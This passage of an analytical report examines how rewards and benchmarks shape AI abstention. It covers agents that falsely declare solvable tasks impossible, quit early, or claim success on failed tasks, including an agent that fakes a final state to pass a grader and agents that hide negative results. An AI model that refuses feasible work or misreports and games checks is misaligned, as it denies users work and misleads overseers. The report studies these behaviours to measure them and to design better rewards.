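The formula gives the threshold for a model that accurately estimates its chance of being right. Real models don't follow their thresholds exactly, so designers can benefit from comparing several models on measured results. The table applies the original costs to the MATH models from *Honesty over Accuracy*. Its last column assumes that a human check costs $2 instead of $8. At that price, the formula gives a penalty of 14.

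| Training penalty | Wrong | Abstained | Cost per 100 problems | Cost with a $2 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.44% | 0.08% | $687 | $687 |
| 1 | 6.25% | 6.13% | $436 | $400 |
| 2 | 6.05% | 8.16% | $445 | $396 |
| 5 | 5.23% | 12.96% | $443 | $366 |
| 10 | 2.75% | 34.39% | $509 | $303 |

Under the original assumptions, models trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 perform almost equally well. The model with a penalty of 1 gives the most correct answers of the three, so there is little reason to train with 5. When checking takes little effort, the most cautious model is clearly the best.

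The penalty that suits deployment may also be too high to start training with. A model that gets 60% of its training questions right breaks even at a penalty of 1.5, so a penalty of 5 meets the first condition for collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov's model collapsed on GSM8K at four times its break-even penalty but stayed selective at 1.25 times break-even. At the lower penalty, it abstained on 11% of the test problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the rest.

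Starting with a low penalty and raising it later may avoid this. At a quarter of the break-even penalty, the model hardly abstained, and in one run its accuracy rose from 71% to 79% within 40 steps. That improvement alone would raise the break-even penalty from about 2.4 to 3.8.

### What to monitor during training

Three measurements can reveal over-abstention while there is still time to change the reward.

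- Coverage on a fixed set of questions that the model solved reliably before training. In Che and colleagues' runs this had collapsed by step 10, so the checks need to start within the first few steps.
- Forced-answer accuracy on the questions the model abstains on, measured with several samples per question and compared with the answer threshold.
- The share of groups in which every response is an abstention. With eight responses per group, this is 43% when the model abstains 90% of the time and 92% when it abstains 99% of the time. Such groups are harmless on hopeless questions, so the share should be measured separately on solvable ones.

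All three depend on recognizing abstentions correctly. Gao and colleagues found that when a language model graded responses as correct, wrong or abstained, training produced ambiguous replies that the grader could count as correct if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they didn't. They therefore used a text search to identify abstentions and had the language model grade only the rest.

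The average reward can't replace these checks, because it can rise while a model stops answering. It is even more misleading under KARL's rule, which gives the highest possible reward to a model that abstains on every question.

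## Do agents learn to declare solvable tasks impossible?

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Its version of "I don't know" is a report that it can't complete the task. Developers have good reason to want such reports. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the investigation, persistence on apparently impossible tasks was one of the patterns that contributed to the incident. But rewarding an agent for reporting that impossible tasks can't be done could also teach it to make false impossibility reports, which say that a task can't be done when it can.

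An agent that falsely reports a task as impossible is not always over-abstaining. Chen and colleagues treat feasibility as a property of the task and its environment, while success also depends on the agent. If a task is feasible but far beyond the agent's ability, stopping is sensible, but the agent should report that it couldn't do the task rather than that the task is impossible.

### Why stopping can pay

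Suppose half the training tasks are impossible and the agent can't tell which. It earns a reward of 1 for completing a possible task or declaring an impossible one impossible, and 0 otherwise. If it completes 30% of the possible tasks it attempts, always attempting earns 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 on average, while declaring every task impossible earns 0.5.

More generally, if the agent completes a share *s* of the possible tasks, declaring every task impossible beats always attempting them when more than *s*/(1 + *s*) of all tasks are impossible.

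| Success rate on possible tasks | Share of impossible tasks above which declaring everything earns more |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 60% | 38% |
| 90% | 47% |

A better policy is to try every task and declare it impossible only after failing. Per 100 tasks, the agent then completes 15 and correctly reports 50 as impossible, for an average reward of 0.65. It also wrongly reports the 35 solvable tasks it failed as impossible, so 41% of its reports are false, and this reward doesn't discourage them.

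Trying first earns only 0.15 more than giving up at once. If training deducts reward for steps or time, that advantage disappears once the average deduction per attempt exceeds 0.15, which can easily happen on long tasks. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that nine models used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens when they continued with an impossible task as when they stopped early. The agent also has to notice that it has failed. If it mistakes all its failures for successes, it never makes a report and earns 0.15.

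Success is also rarer on longer tasks. If any mistake is fatal, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 36% of 50-step tasks and 13% of 100-step tasks. Longer tasks also give it more chances to quit. With a 1% chance of quitting at each step, 63% of 100-step attempts end early. Under GRPO, a small reward for quitting can be enough to make agents favor it, as it was for the search agents in the AWA-RL study.

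GRPO adds a further asymmetry. Declaring an impossible task impossible always scores higher than the failed attempts in the same group, but on a possible task, only a successful attempt pushes the agent away from declaring it impossible. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, so hard but possible tasks do little to discourage false declarations.

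Task designers usually know which tasks are possible, so the reward can penalize false reports of impossibility. With a 1-point penalty for each, declaring everything impossible averages 0, always attempting still averages 0.15, and trying first averages 0.30.

### GPT-5's training on infeasible tasks

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a real reward of this kind. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't. To train gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, OpenAI built tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them.

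Some tasks were coding problems that the model could not finish, either because they were too large or because of an obstacle it could not remove, such as missing network access. Other tasks required a tool, such as a web browser, that the researchers had disabled or set to return errors. In the rest, the user's request lacked something essential, such as the image it asked about.

The table compares the two models on related tests. The first three rows show how often each model responded deceptively, and the last shows how often it abstained when it should have.

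| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

On the coding tasks, deception fell for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. These are large improvements in honesty, but none of the four tests measures how often a model declares a solvable task impossible. The first three use tasks with something broken or missing, and the AbstentionBench figure counts only questions on which the model should abstain, so a model that declared every task impossible could get a perfect score on all four.

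OpenAI also reports that GPT-5 outperformed its earlier models on benchmarks, so GPT-5 can't have given up on nearly every task. It could still have wrongly given up on a few percent of them.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either, because o3 and gpt-5-thinking differ in many other ways. OpenAI's description of the training doesn't include the size of the reward or the share of infeasible tasks, so we can't place GPT-5 in the table of break-even shares above.

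Labeling tasks as too large carries a particular risk because whether a task is too large depends on the model and its budget, whereas a missing network connection blocks any agent. If the model improves during training but the labels stay the same, it may still be rewarded for declining tasks it could now finish.

### When the prompt offers a way out

Agents declared solvable tasks impossible well before GPT-5. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on 812 tasks using working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop and a discussion forum. A few tasks were impossible, such as finding the shop's phone number when the site didn't list one, so the prompt told agents to stop if they believed a task was impossible. With this instruction, GPT-4 called 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible.

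Zhou and colleagues then removed the instruction. The table shows the success rates, where success on an impossible task means recognizing that it is impossible.

| Model and prompt | Feasible tasks | Impossible tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with the instruction | 8.63% | 77.78% | 11.70% |
| GPT-4, without it | 13.02% | 44.44% | 14.41% |
| GPT-3.5, with the instruction | 6.44% | 58.33% | 8.75% |
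| GPT-3.5, without it | 6.06% | 8.33% | 6.16% |

The percentages imply that there were 776 feasible tasks and 36 impossible ones. Removing the instruction gained GPT-4 34 successes on feasible tasks and lost it 12 on impossible ones. Since GPT-4 had called about 426 feasible tasks impossible, the gain suggests that it could have completed only about 8% of those. The reports were false, because people completed 77% of the feasible tasks they tried, but most of them replaced failures. (This is a rough estimate. GPT-4 sometimes declared tasks impossible even without the instruction, so removing it was not a forced-answer test.)

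At these success rates, the instruction would raise GPT-4's total score if more than about 12% of the tasks were impossible.

More recent models often fail to stop even when the prompt tells them to. Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 2,327 tasks, each with a fixed set of tools, and then removed the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 tasks that should be impossible, and human annotators confirmed that 94.7% of a sample of 283 were. The prompt told each model to check whether it had the tools it needed and to reply "STOP" if it didn't.

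GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, the lowest average among the nine models, and Qwen3.5-9B continued on 73.9%. Cheng and colleagues do not separately report how often the models made the opposite error of stopping on the original, feasible tasks. Their combined score counts both these stops and failed attempts as failures.

The success rates limit how often the model could have wrongly stopped on solvable tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 83.3% of the original tasks in BFCL, one of the four datasets, so it wrongly stopped on at most 16.7% of them. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, it completed only 19.4%, so the limit is 80.6%, which is too high to be useful.

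The missing figure matters most for the best result. When one model planned each task and another carried out the plan, the rate of wrongly continuing fell as low as 2.6%. But the researchers ran these pairs only on the impossible tasks. To calculate a combined score, they used the second model's success rate from its solo runs. A planner that rejected every task would therefore have scored perfectly on the impossible tasks, with no penalty for rejecting the feasible ones.

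It is also unclear which of the altered tasks were really impossible. For each of the nine models, the number of altered tasks the paper lists as correctly completed equals the number on which the model failed to stop (223 for GPT-5.5). Either the models were right every time they continued, or the two counts record the same thing. If the answers were right, continuing was a mistake mainly because the prompt forbade models from replacing a missing tool with their own knowledge.

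The definition of "impossible" would matter even more in training. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) studies agents that click and type in graphical interfaces. It calls an instruction infeasible if the instruction makes no sense or the current screen doesn't support it, such as "click the red button" when all visible buttons are blue. The agent should then end the task. On a real website, though, the red button might be further down the page. An agent rewarded for ending such tasks would also need practice on tasks where it has to scroll.

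### Stopping without a reason

An agent can also give up without claiming that anything is impossible. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents the same 100 research tasks, mostly based on recent papers. An AI judge read the logs, code and reports from all 800 runs and looked for 45 kinds of failure, including premature termination, which means giving up at the first sign of difficulty.

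The judge found it in 129 runs, or 16.1%. The rate ranged from 6% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 44% for GPT-5 mini. In the run that Fei and colleagues describe, Qwen3.7-max wrote a hypothesis, said it was ready for its next instruction and stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had run no experiments and met no obstacle.

That looks more like a chat habit of finishing a turn and waiting for the user than a decision that the task was too hard. Another Qwen3.7-max run ended similarly. The agent started a background job, asked what the user would like to focus on next and ended its turn. No user was there to reply, and the system killed the unfinished job.

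A run by GLM-5.2 comes closer to a false impossibility report. Processes left over from the agent's earlier attempts had jammed the graphics processor, but the agent concluded that the strongest available image-restoration models were broken or impractically slow on its hardware. It identified the actual cause at one point but still switched to a weaker model, and its results fell short of the published best.

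The study provides little evidence that GPT-5 mini's high rate comes from GPT-5's training on infeasible tasks. OpenAI describes that training for gpt-5-thinking, not for the smaller model. GPT-5 mini was also the only model that ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, so the software could explain the difference. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that limits on time and tokens may also have caused some of the early stops.

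Agents failed to stop or change course at least as often. The judge found that they persisted with a dead end in 162 runs, and exaggerated their findings or hid negative results in 625.

### Agents that claim success instead

The desktop agent in Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues' *CURA* (2026) shows that the same model can behave very differently in different roles. The researchers ran it on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, 27 of which were impossible. Before the agent changed anything, a separate feasibility check inspected files and windows and searched the web. The check refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the 334 feasible ones, so the true rate of false refusals on similar tasks is probably below 1%.

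Tasks that passed the check went to a planner and then to an executor, which operated the computer. The executor could also declare failure, but it never did so in about 9,100 calls. It reported success on 64 of the 71 tasks it failed to complete. In one failed run, it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported the task as done.

The check and the executor both used Qwen3.7-plus, which the researchers did not fine-tune, so the difference between them must come from their instructions and tools, when each made its decision, or the tasks each saw. The check's job was easier in one respect, because it only had to decide whether to go ahead. The result is good evidence that a system can decline impossible tasks without giving up on possible ones, at least when it gathers evidence first.

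Kumar and colleagues also built a monitor that checks the executor for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions. Stopping each run when the monitor raised an alarm would have saved 28.3% of the tokens, but the share of tasks fully completed would have fallen from 80.3% to 72.3%. An external stopping rule, like a trained tendency to give up, can therefore end runs that would have succeeded. Bringing in a stronger model after an alarm instead raised the share to 84.5%.

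Reinforcement learning can also lead an agent to fake a result instead of reporting a real obstacle. *Tmax* (2026) describes a command-line agent with 9 billion parameters that could not find the original files for a document-processing task. After reinforcement learning, the agent noted that it could not complete the task perfectly without them. It then guessed that the grader would check only the final state of the system and created that state by hand. The attempt scored 0. A reward based only on the final state is a two-way reward, so an honest report of missing files gets a lower average reward than a fake that has any chance of passing.

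### What happens when only abstention counts

Chen and colleagues changed what an agent's score rewarded and then measured false abstentions. They used an automated search to rewrite the agent's harness, the prompts and control software around GPT-5.5, without training the model itself. In each round, the search proposed changes, tested them and kept the best-scoring version.

The blocked tasks were feasible command-line and retail tasks altered so that they could not be completed. In one, the agent had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. One search scored the harness only on blocked tasks, giving credit when the agent stopped, did not fake a result and named the right obstacle. A second search also gave credit for solving feasible tasks.

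Before any search, GPT-5.5's main problem was failing to stop. It identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked command-line tasks but met all the conditions for credit in only 26. The abstention-only search raised the share of blocked tasks that earned credit from 45.3% to 93.8%, and the two-sided search raised it from 53.1% to 76.6%. These figures come from the same tasks that guided the searches, so they probably overstate the improvement.

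The researchers then ran both harnesses three times on 45 feasible command-line tasks that neither search had used.

| Search objective | Wrongly abstained | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention only | 4.4% | 55.6% |
| Abstention and solving | 0.7% | 63.7% |

The difference is in the direction the payoff example predicts, but the percentages correspond to only about six wrongful abstentions in 135 runs, compared with one. The extra abstentions also account for less than half of the 8.1-point gap in tasks solved, even if the agent would have solved every task it declined.

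In the retail tasks, the abstention-only harness cut the number of feasible tasks solved from 19 of 32 to 9, while the two-sided harness still solved 19. The published chart appears to show no wrongful abstentions for either harness. The abstention-only harness probably made the agent worse at the tasks in some way other than causing it to give up, since its score did not penalize a loss of that ability.

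Chen and colleagues caution that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective, because the two searches also started separately and used different sets of tasks.

Their scoring rule discourages agents from declaring everything impossible by giving credit only when they name the right obstacle. In the earlier example, an agent that declared every task impossible and guessed the obstacle correctly 20% of the time would earn 0.10, compared with 0.5 without this requirement and 0.15 from always attempting. The researchers also had to check that the agent itself wrote the report. In a separate test, a harness that filed reports automatically would have received credit on 53 of 64 blocked tasks without any decision by the agent.

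### Which stops can we attribute to a reward?

The table sorts the agent studies by what is known about the reward for stopping.

| Case | Stopped on feasible tasks | Known reward for stopping | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking (OpenAI) | No figure | Yes, in training | – |
| GPT-4 on websites (Zhou and colleagues) | 54.9% | None | Prompt, weak ability |
| Nine models with missing tools (Cheng and colleagues) | No separate figure | None | Prompt |
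| Research agents (Fei and colleagues) | 16.1% of runs | None | Habit of ending the turn, limits on time and tokens |
| Feasibility check (Kumar and colleagues) | 0 of 334 | None | – |
| GPT-5.5 with a rewritten harness (Chen and colleagues) | 4.4% or 0.7% | Yes, in the search | Other differences between the searches |

GPT-5 is the only model here that we know was rewarded in training for admitting defeat, and we have no figure for how often it wrongly reports that a task is impossible. The simpler explanation for the highest measured rate, GPT-4's 54.9%, is that the prompt invited the agent to stop and the agent could do few of the tasks anyway. Companies rarely publish their training rewards, so rewards could have contributed to the other cases too, but those studies' results can be explained without them.

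Cheng and colleagues infer that training choices matter more than size in whether a model stops. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 405-billion-parameter model more often failed to stop than the 70-billion-parameter one, while larger Qwen3.5 models generally stopped more reliably. The researchers suggest that Llama's training favored continued engagement over refusal, but they did not test this by changing the training.

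The stronger causal evidence comes from simpler settings, such as Arora and colleagues' mazes and the questions in *Abstain-R1*, where researchers varied the reward for abstaining and saw unnecessary abstention change with it. The agents in the AWA-RL study worked over several steps, but they abstained from answering questions and did not have to judge whether a task was possible. These experiments make it likely that a badly balanced reward would produce false impossibility reports in agents with more tools and longer tasks, but they don't measure how often current training does so.

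Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one agent on the same mix of feasible and impossible tasks, changing only the reward for declaring a task impossible. They could then count how often each copy falsely reports that a task is impossible, using feasible tasks that the agent reliably completed before training. For each false report, they could run a forced-answer test by restoring the task to the point where the agent stopped and making the agent continue from there several times. If the agent fails, it may have already reached a state it couldn't recover from, so the researchers should also restart the task from the beginning.

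## Do current public models abstain too much?

AI labs seldom publish the rewards they use in training, so most evidence about public models comes from test scores. Some of these scores improve when a model abstains on questions it could have answered, which makes over-abstention hard to detect.

### How four measures treat silence and guessing

The table shows how four policies would score for a model that would get 40 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. The net score is correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. The hallucination rate, as leaderboards often define it, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that aren't correct, including abstentions. Rely is the score Gao and colleagues used to compare training methods, following a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues.

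| Policy | Correct / wrong / abstained | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate | Rely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 40 / 60 / 0 | 40% | −20 | 100% | 40 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Abstain on a random half | 20 / 30 / 50 | 20% | −10 | 37.5% | 45 |
| Abstain only where it would be wrong | 40 / 0 / 60 | 40% | 40 | 0% | 64 |

A model that abstains on every question gets a perfect hallucination rate, the same as the ideal policy in the last row. It also gets a better net score than any model that gives more wrong answers than correct ones, but it gets the lowest possible score on accuracy and Rely.

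Over-abstention can lower a model's hallucination rate because correct answers are not in the denominator. A model with 50 correct answers, 25 wrong ones and 25 abstentions has a rate of 50%. If it starts abstaining on half the questions it used to get right and still makes the same errors, the rate falls to 33%.

Rely has a different weakness. The three shares add up to 1, so its formula reduces to

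correct + abstained × (1 − abstained)

The second term peaks at 25 points when the model abstains on half the questions, regardless of which ones. This is why, in the table, abstaining at random beats answering everything. Beyond one half, every further abstention lowers the term, even a justified one. A model that knows 10% of the answers and abstains on the rest gets a Rely score of 19. If it also answers another 40% of the questions and gets them all wrong, its score rises to 35. Rely therefore penalizes both answering everything and abstaining on everything, but on a very hard test it can favor a model that guesses.

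### AA-Omniscience in 2025

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark that deducts points for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each has a short, exact answer, and models must answer from memory. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

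A grading model sorts the responses into correct, partly correct, wrong and not attempted. The main metric is the net score, in which partly correct answers count as zero. On a question about the heating value of coal coke, for instance, "24.8" is correct and "25" is partly correct, so a vague answer scores the same as not answering. Answering raises the expected net score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure will abstain on some questions where an attempt would gain points on average.

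Only three of the 36 models scored above zero in November 2025, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate (the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly) was 81%, so it got about 49% of all the questions wrong. A model with a negative score would have done better by always abstaining, so at this penalty nearly all of these models were guessing too much.

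Even the most cautious model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. This model attempted only 42% of questions, while the next lowest attempt rate was 65%. It was almost certainly Claude 4.5 Haiku, which was right on 16% of questions and wrong on about 22%.

### What caution cost the Gemini models

Scores then rose quickly. Soon after the launch, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 13. Its hallucination rate was 88%, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports. (That article defines the rate as a share of all answers, which is impossible for a model that got 54% right.)

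Google's next two large models abstained much more. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. By September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put the next model's rate at 15%. The table combines these rates with Artificial Analysis' accuracy figures. The wrong and abstained shares are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

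| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 38.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 7.5% | 42.5% |

The first step removed about 16 wrong answers and one correct answer per 100 questions. The second removed 15 wrong answers and five correct ones. If the models all knew the same facts, about 6% of the answers removed in the first step were correct, and 25% of those removed in the second. Both are below the 50% threshold, so the extra abstentions raised the net score. But the second step removed more correct answers for each error avoided, as also happened in experiments with larger penalties.

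The models don't know exactly the same facts, but Argon probably knows at least as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro, since it scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' overall index of ability and Gemini scored 30. Argon's five missing correct answers are therefore more likely due to caution than ignorance, and the true loss from caution could be larger than five.

### The late-2026 standings

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the question set with version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy or were public and adds new ones. The new version has 3,000 questions. Most models score lower on it, so scores are comparable only within a version.

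The table shows the leading models at the start of November, based on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Where Artificial Analysis gives only some of the figures, the rest are calculated from its definitions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
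| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), older questions | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% | 43 |

GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on the new questions is 50%. Carbon was open only to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested it. It became generally available on November 10 (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*).

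These models have similar net scores, but Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more correct answers and about 13 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Carbon. If a correct answer earns one point, Carbon scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is also one point, and Opus 5.5 scores higher when the penalty is less than about 0.6 points.

On the older questions, Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same, at 42 and 43. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, Argon would score about 28 and GPT-6 Astra about 6. With a penalty of one half, GPT-6 Astra would lead with about 54 to Argon's 46. A user could fairly call Argon too cautious if they check every answer anyway, or say that GPT-6 Astra guesses too much if they act on answers without checking them.

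According to Artificial Analysis, its overall index scores AA-Omniscience by yet another rule, with up to 10 points out of 100 for accuracy and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate. A model that never answers would get 5 points, while one that answers everything and is right 40% of the time would get 4. Under this rule, more accurate models also need a higher chance of being right to benefit from answering. Each correct answer reduces the number of responses in the hallucination rate's denominator, so each error counts for more. For a model with Carbon's results, one more attempt raises the index only if its chance of being right is above about 58%. With Opus 5.5's results, the threshold is about 84%. A developer training for this index would therefore have reason to make a strong model abstain on questions it gets right 75% of the time.

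Ranking first on hallucination rate alone is even easier for a model that rarely answers. In August, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has one billion parameters, judging by its name. The most accurate model at the time got 65% of the questions right, so MiniCPM5-1B must have left at least a third of them without a full answer, and probably nearly all.

### A rate of 4.2%

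*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) attributes the 4.2% figure to AA-Omniscience v1.1. Artificial Analysis' own article gives 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon, so Voss seems to have confused the two Gemini 4 models.

The 4.2% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all questions. Voss describes it as the lowest rate among models that get at least 45% of questions right. A model at exactly 45% would answer about 2% of all questions wrong (4.2% of the remaining 55%) and would abstain or be partly correct on about 53%.

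Whether abstaining on half the questions is excessive depends on how the model would have done on the 53 it skipped. A model that would have failed on all of them was right to skip them, while one that would reliably have answered ten and failed on the rest is over-abstaining on those ten. Every measure in the first table would be the same for both models.

Argon is a real example of this pattern. Its abstentions were probably justified on average at a penalty of 1. It would need an overall accuracy above 73% to be right on more than half of the 50 questions it skipped, and the most accurate model on the leaderboard reaches only 68%. But it could still be over-abstaining on many individual questions. Suppose it would be right 90% of the time on ten of the skipped questions and 5% of the time on the other forty. Its overall accuracy if made to answer every question would then be 59%, which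 is plausible.

Carbon's results hint that Argon may be abstaining too much. Carbon gives 10 more correct answers per 100 questions than Argon and only two or three more wrong ones, so about 80% of its extra answers are right. If Argon knows the same facts, it is skipping questions well worth attempting. But Carbon is also stronger overall, by nine points on the index, and may simply know more.

### GPT-5 and SimpleQA

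A model can abstain more without giving many fewer correct answers. OpenAI tested its GPT-5 models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of all questions answered wrongly, so subtracting the correct and wrong shares from 100% gives the share of abstentions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
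| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |

OpenAI presents gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini. Per 100 questions, the newer model abstained on 51 more, and gave 49 fewer wrong answers and only two fewer correct ones, so o4-mini still has higher accuracy. If both models know the same facts, about one in 25 of the extra abstentions replaced a correct answer.

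The newer model may have been able to answer more questions correctly than o4-mini, in which case it withheld more than two correct answers. But there is little sign that it abstained too much overall. It was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted, so with a penalty of 1, answering still lost points on average. The even smaller gpt-5-thinking-nano abstained on 58% of questions but was right on only about a quarter of the rest. A model that can answer few questions correctly can therefore abstain often and still guess too much.

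OpenAI also checked replies to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and found that gpt-5-thinking had 78% fewer responses with a major factual error than o3. But a reply of "I don't know" contains no factual error, so this measure can't detect needless abstentions.

### Too much guessing or too much caution?

For most public models, there is stronger evidence of too much guessing than of too much abstention. At a penalty of 1, a negative net score proves that a model guesses too much, and nearly every model tested in November 2025 had one. The leading models now score far above zero, so that proof no longer applies to them. But when Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra don't answer correctly, they give a wrong answer instead of abstaining about half the time, even though they are told to answer only if confident. AbstentionBench and the prompting tests also found far too little abstention,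 though they used older models.

The evidence that current public models abstain too much comes from a few models and indirect comparisons. Argon is the most likely example, because it got fewer questions right than a weaker predecessor. GPT-4o once abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%. In FinCutBench, GPT-6 Astra answered only a few questions about recent financial events when it was allowed to say "I don't know", although it guesses freely on AA-Omniscience. The same model can therefore be cautious on some kinds of questions and reckless on others, which a single average would hide.

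The AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA figures don't come from forced-answer tests. Che and colleagues could run such a test because they used small open models and could set each model's first output. Someone testing a commercial model could instead tell it to answer every question it had skipped, asking each one many times. FinCutBench does part of this, but lucky guesses make its comparison less clear.

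There is even less evidence about needless "I don't know" replies in everyday use. Abstention rates on AA-Omniscience don't apply there, because its designers selected questions that leading models find hard. Voss mentions a 2026 study by First Page Sage in which AI platforms that declined to answer more often also hallucinated less. Platforms that declined at random would show the same pattern, so we can't tell from it whether users lost good answers.

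Even a clear finding that a public model abstains too much would not show why. OpenAI's description of GPT-5's training doesn't give the size of the reward for admitting failure. Argon's low hallucination rate could come from a penalty for wrong answers, fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know", or a strict reading of the benchmark's instructions, and its scores would look the same in each case.
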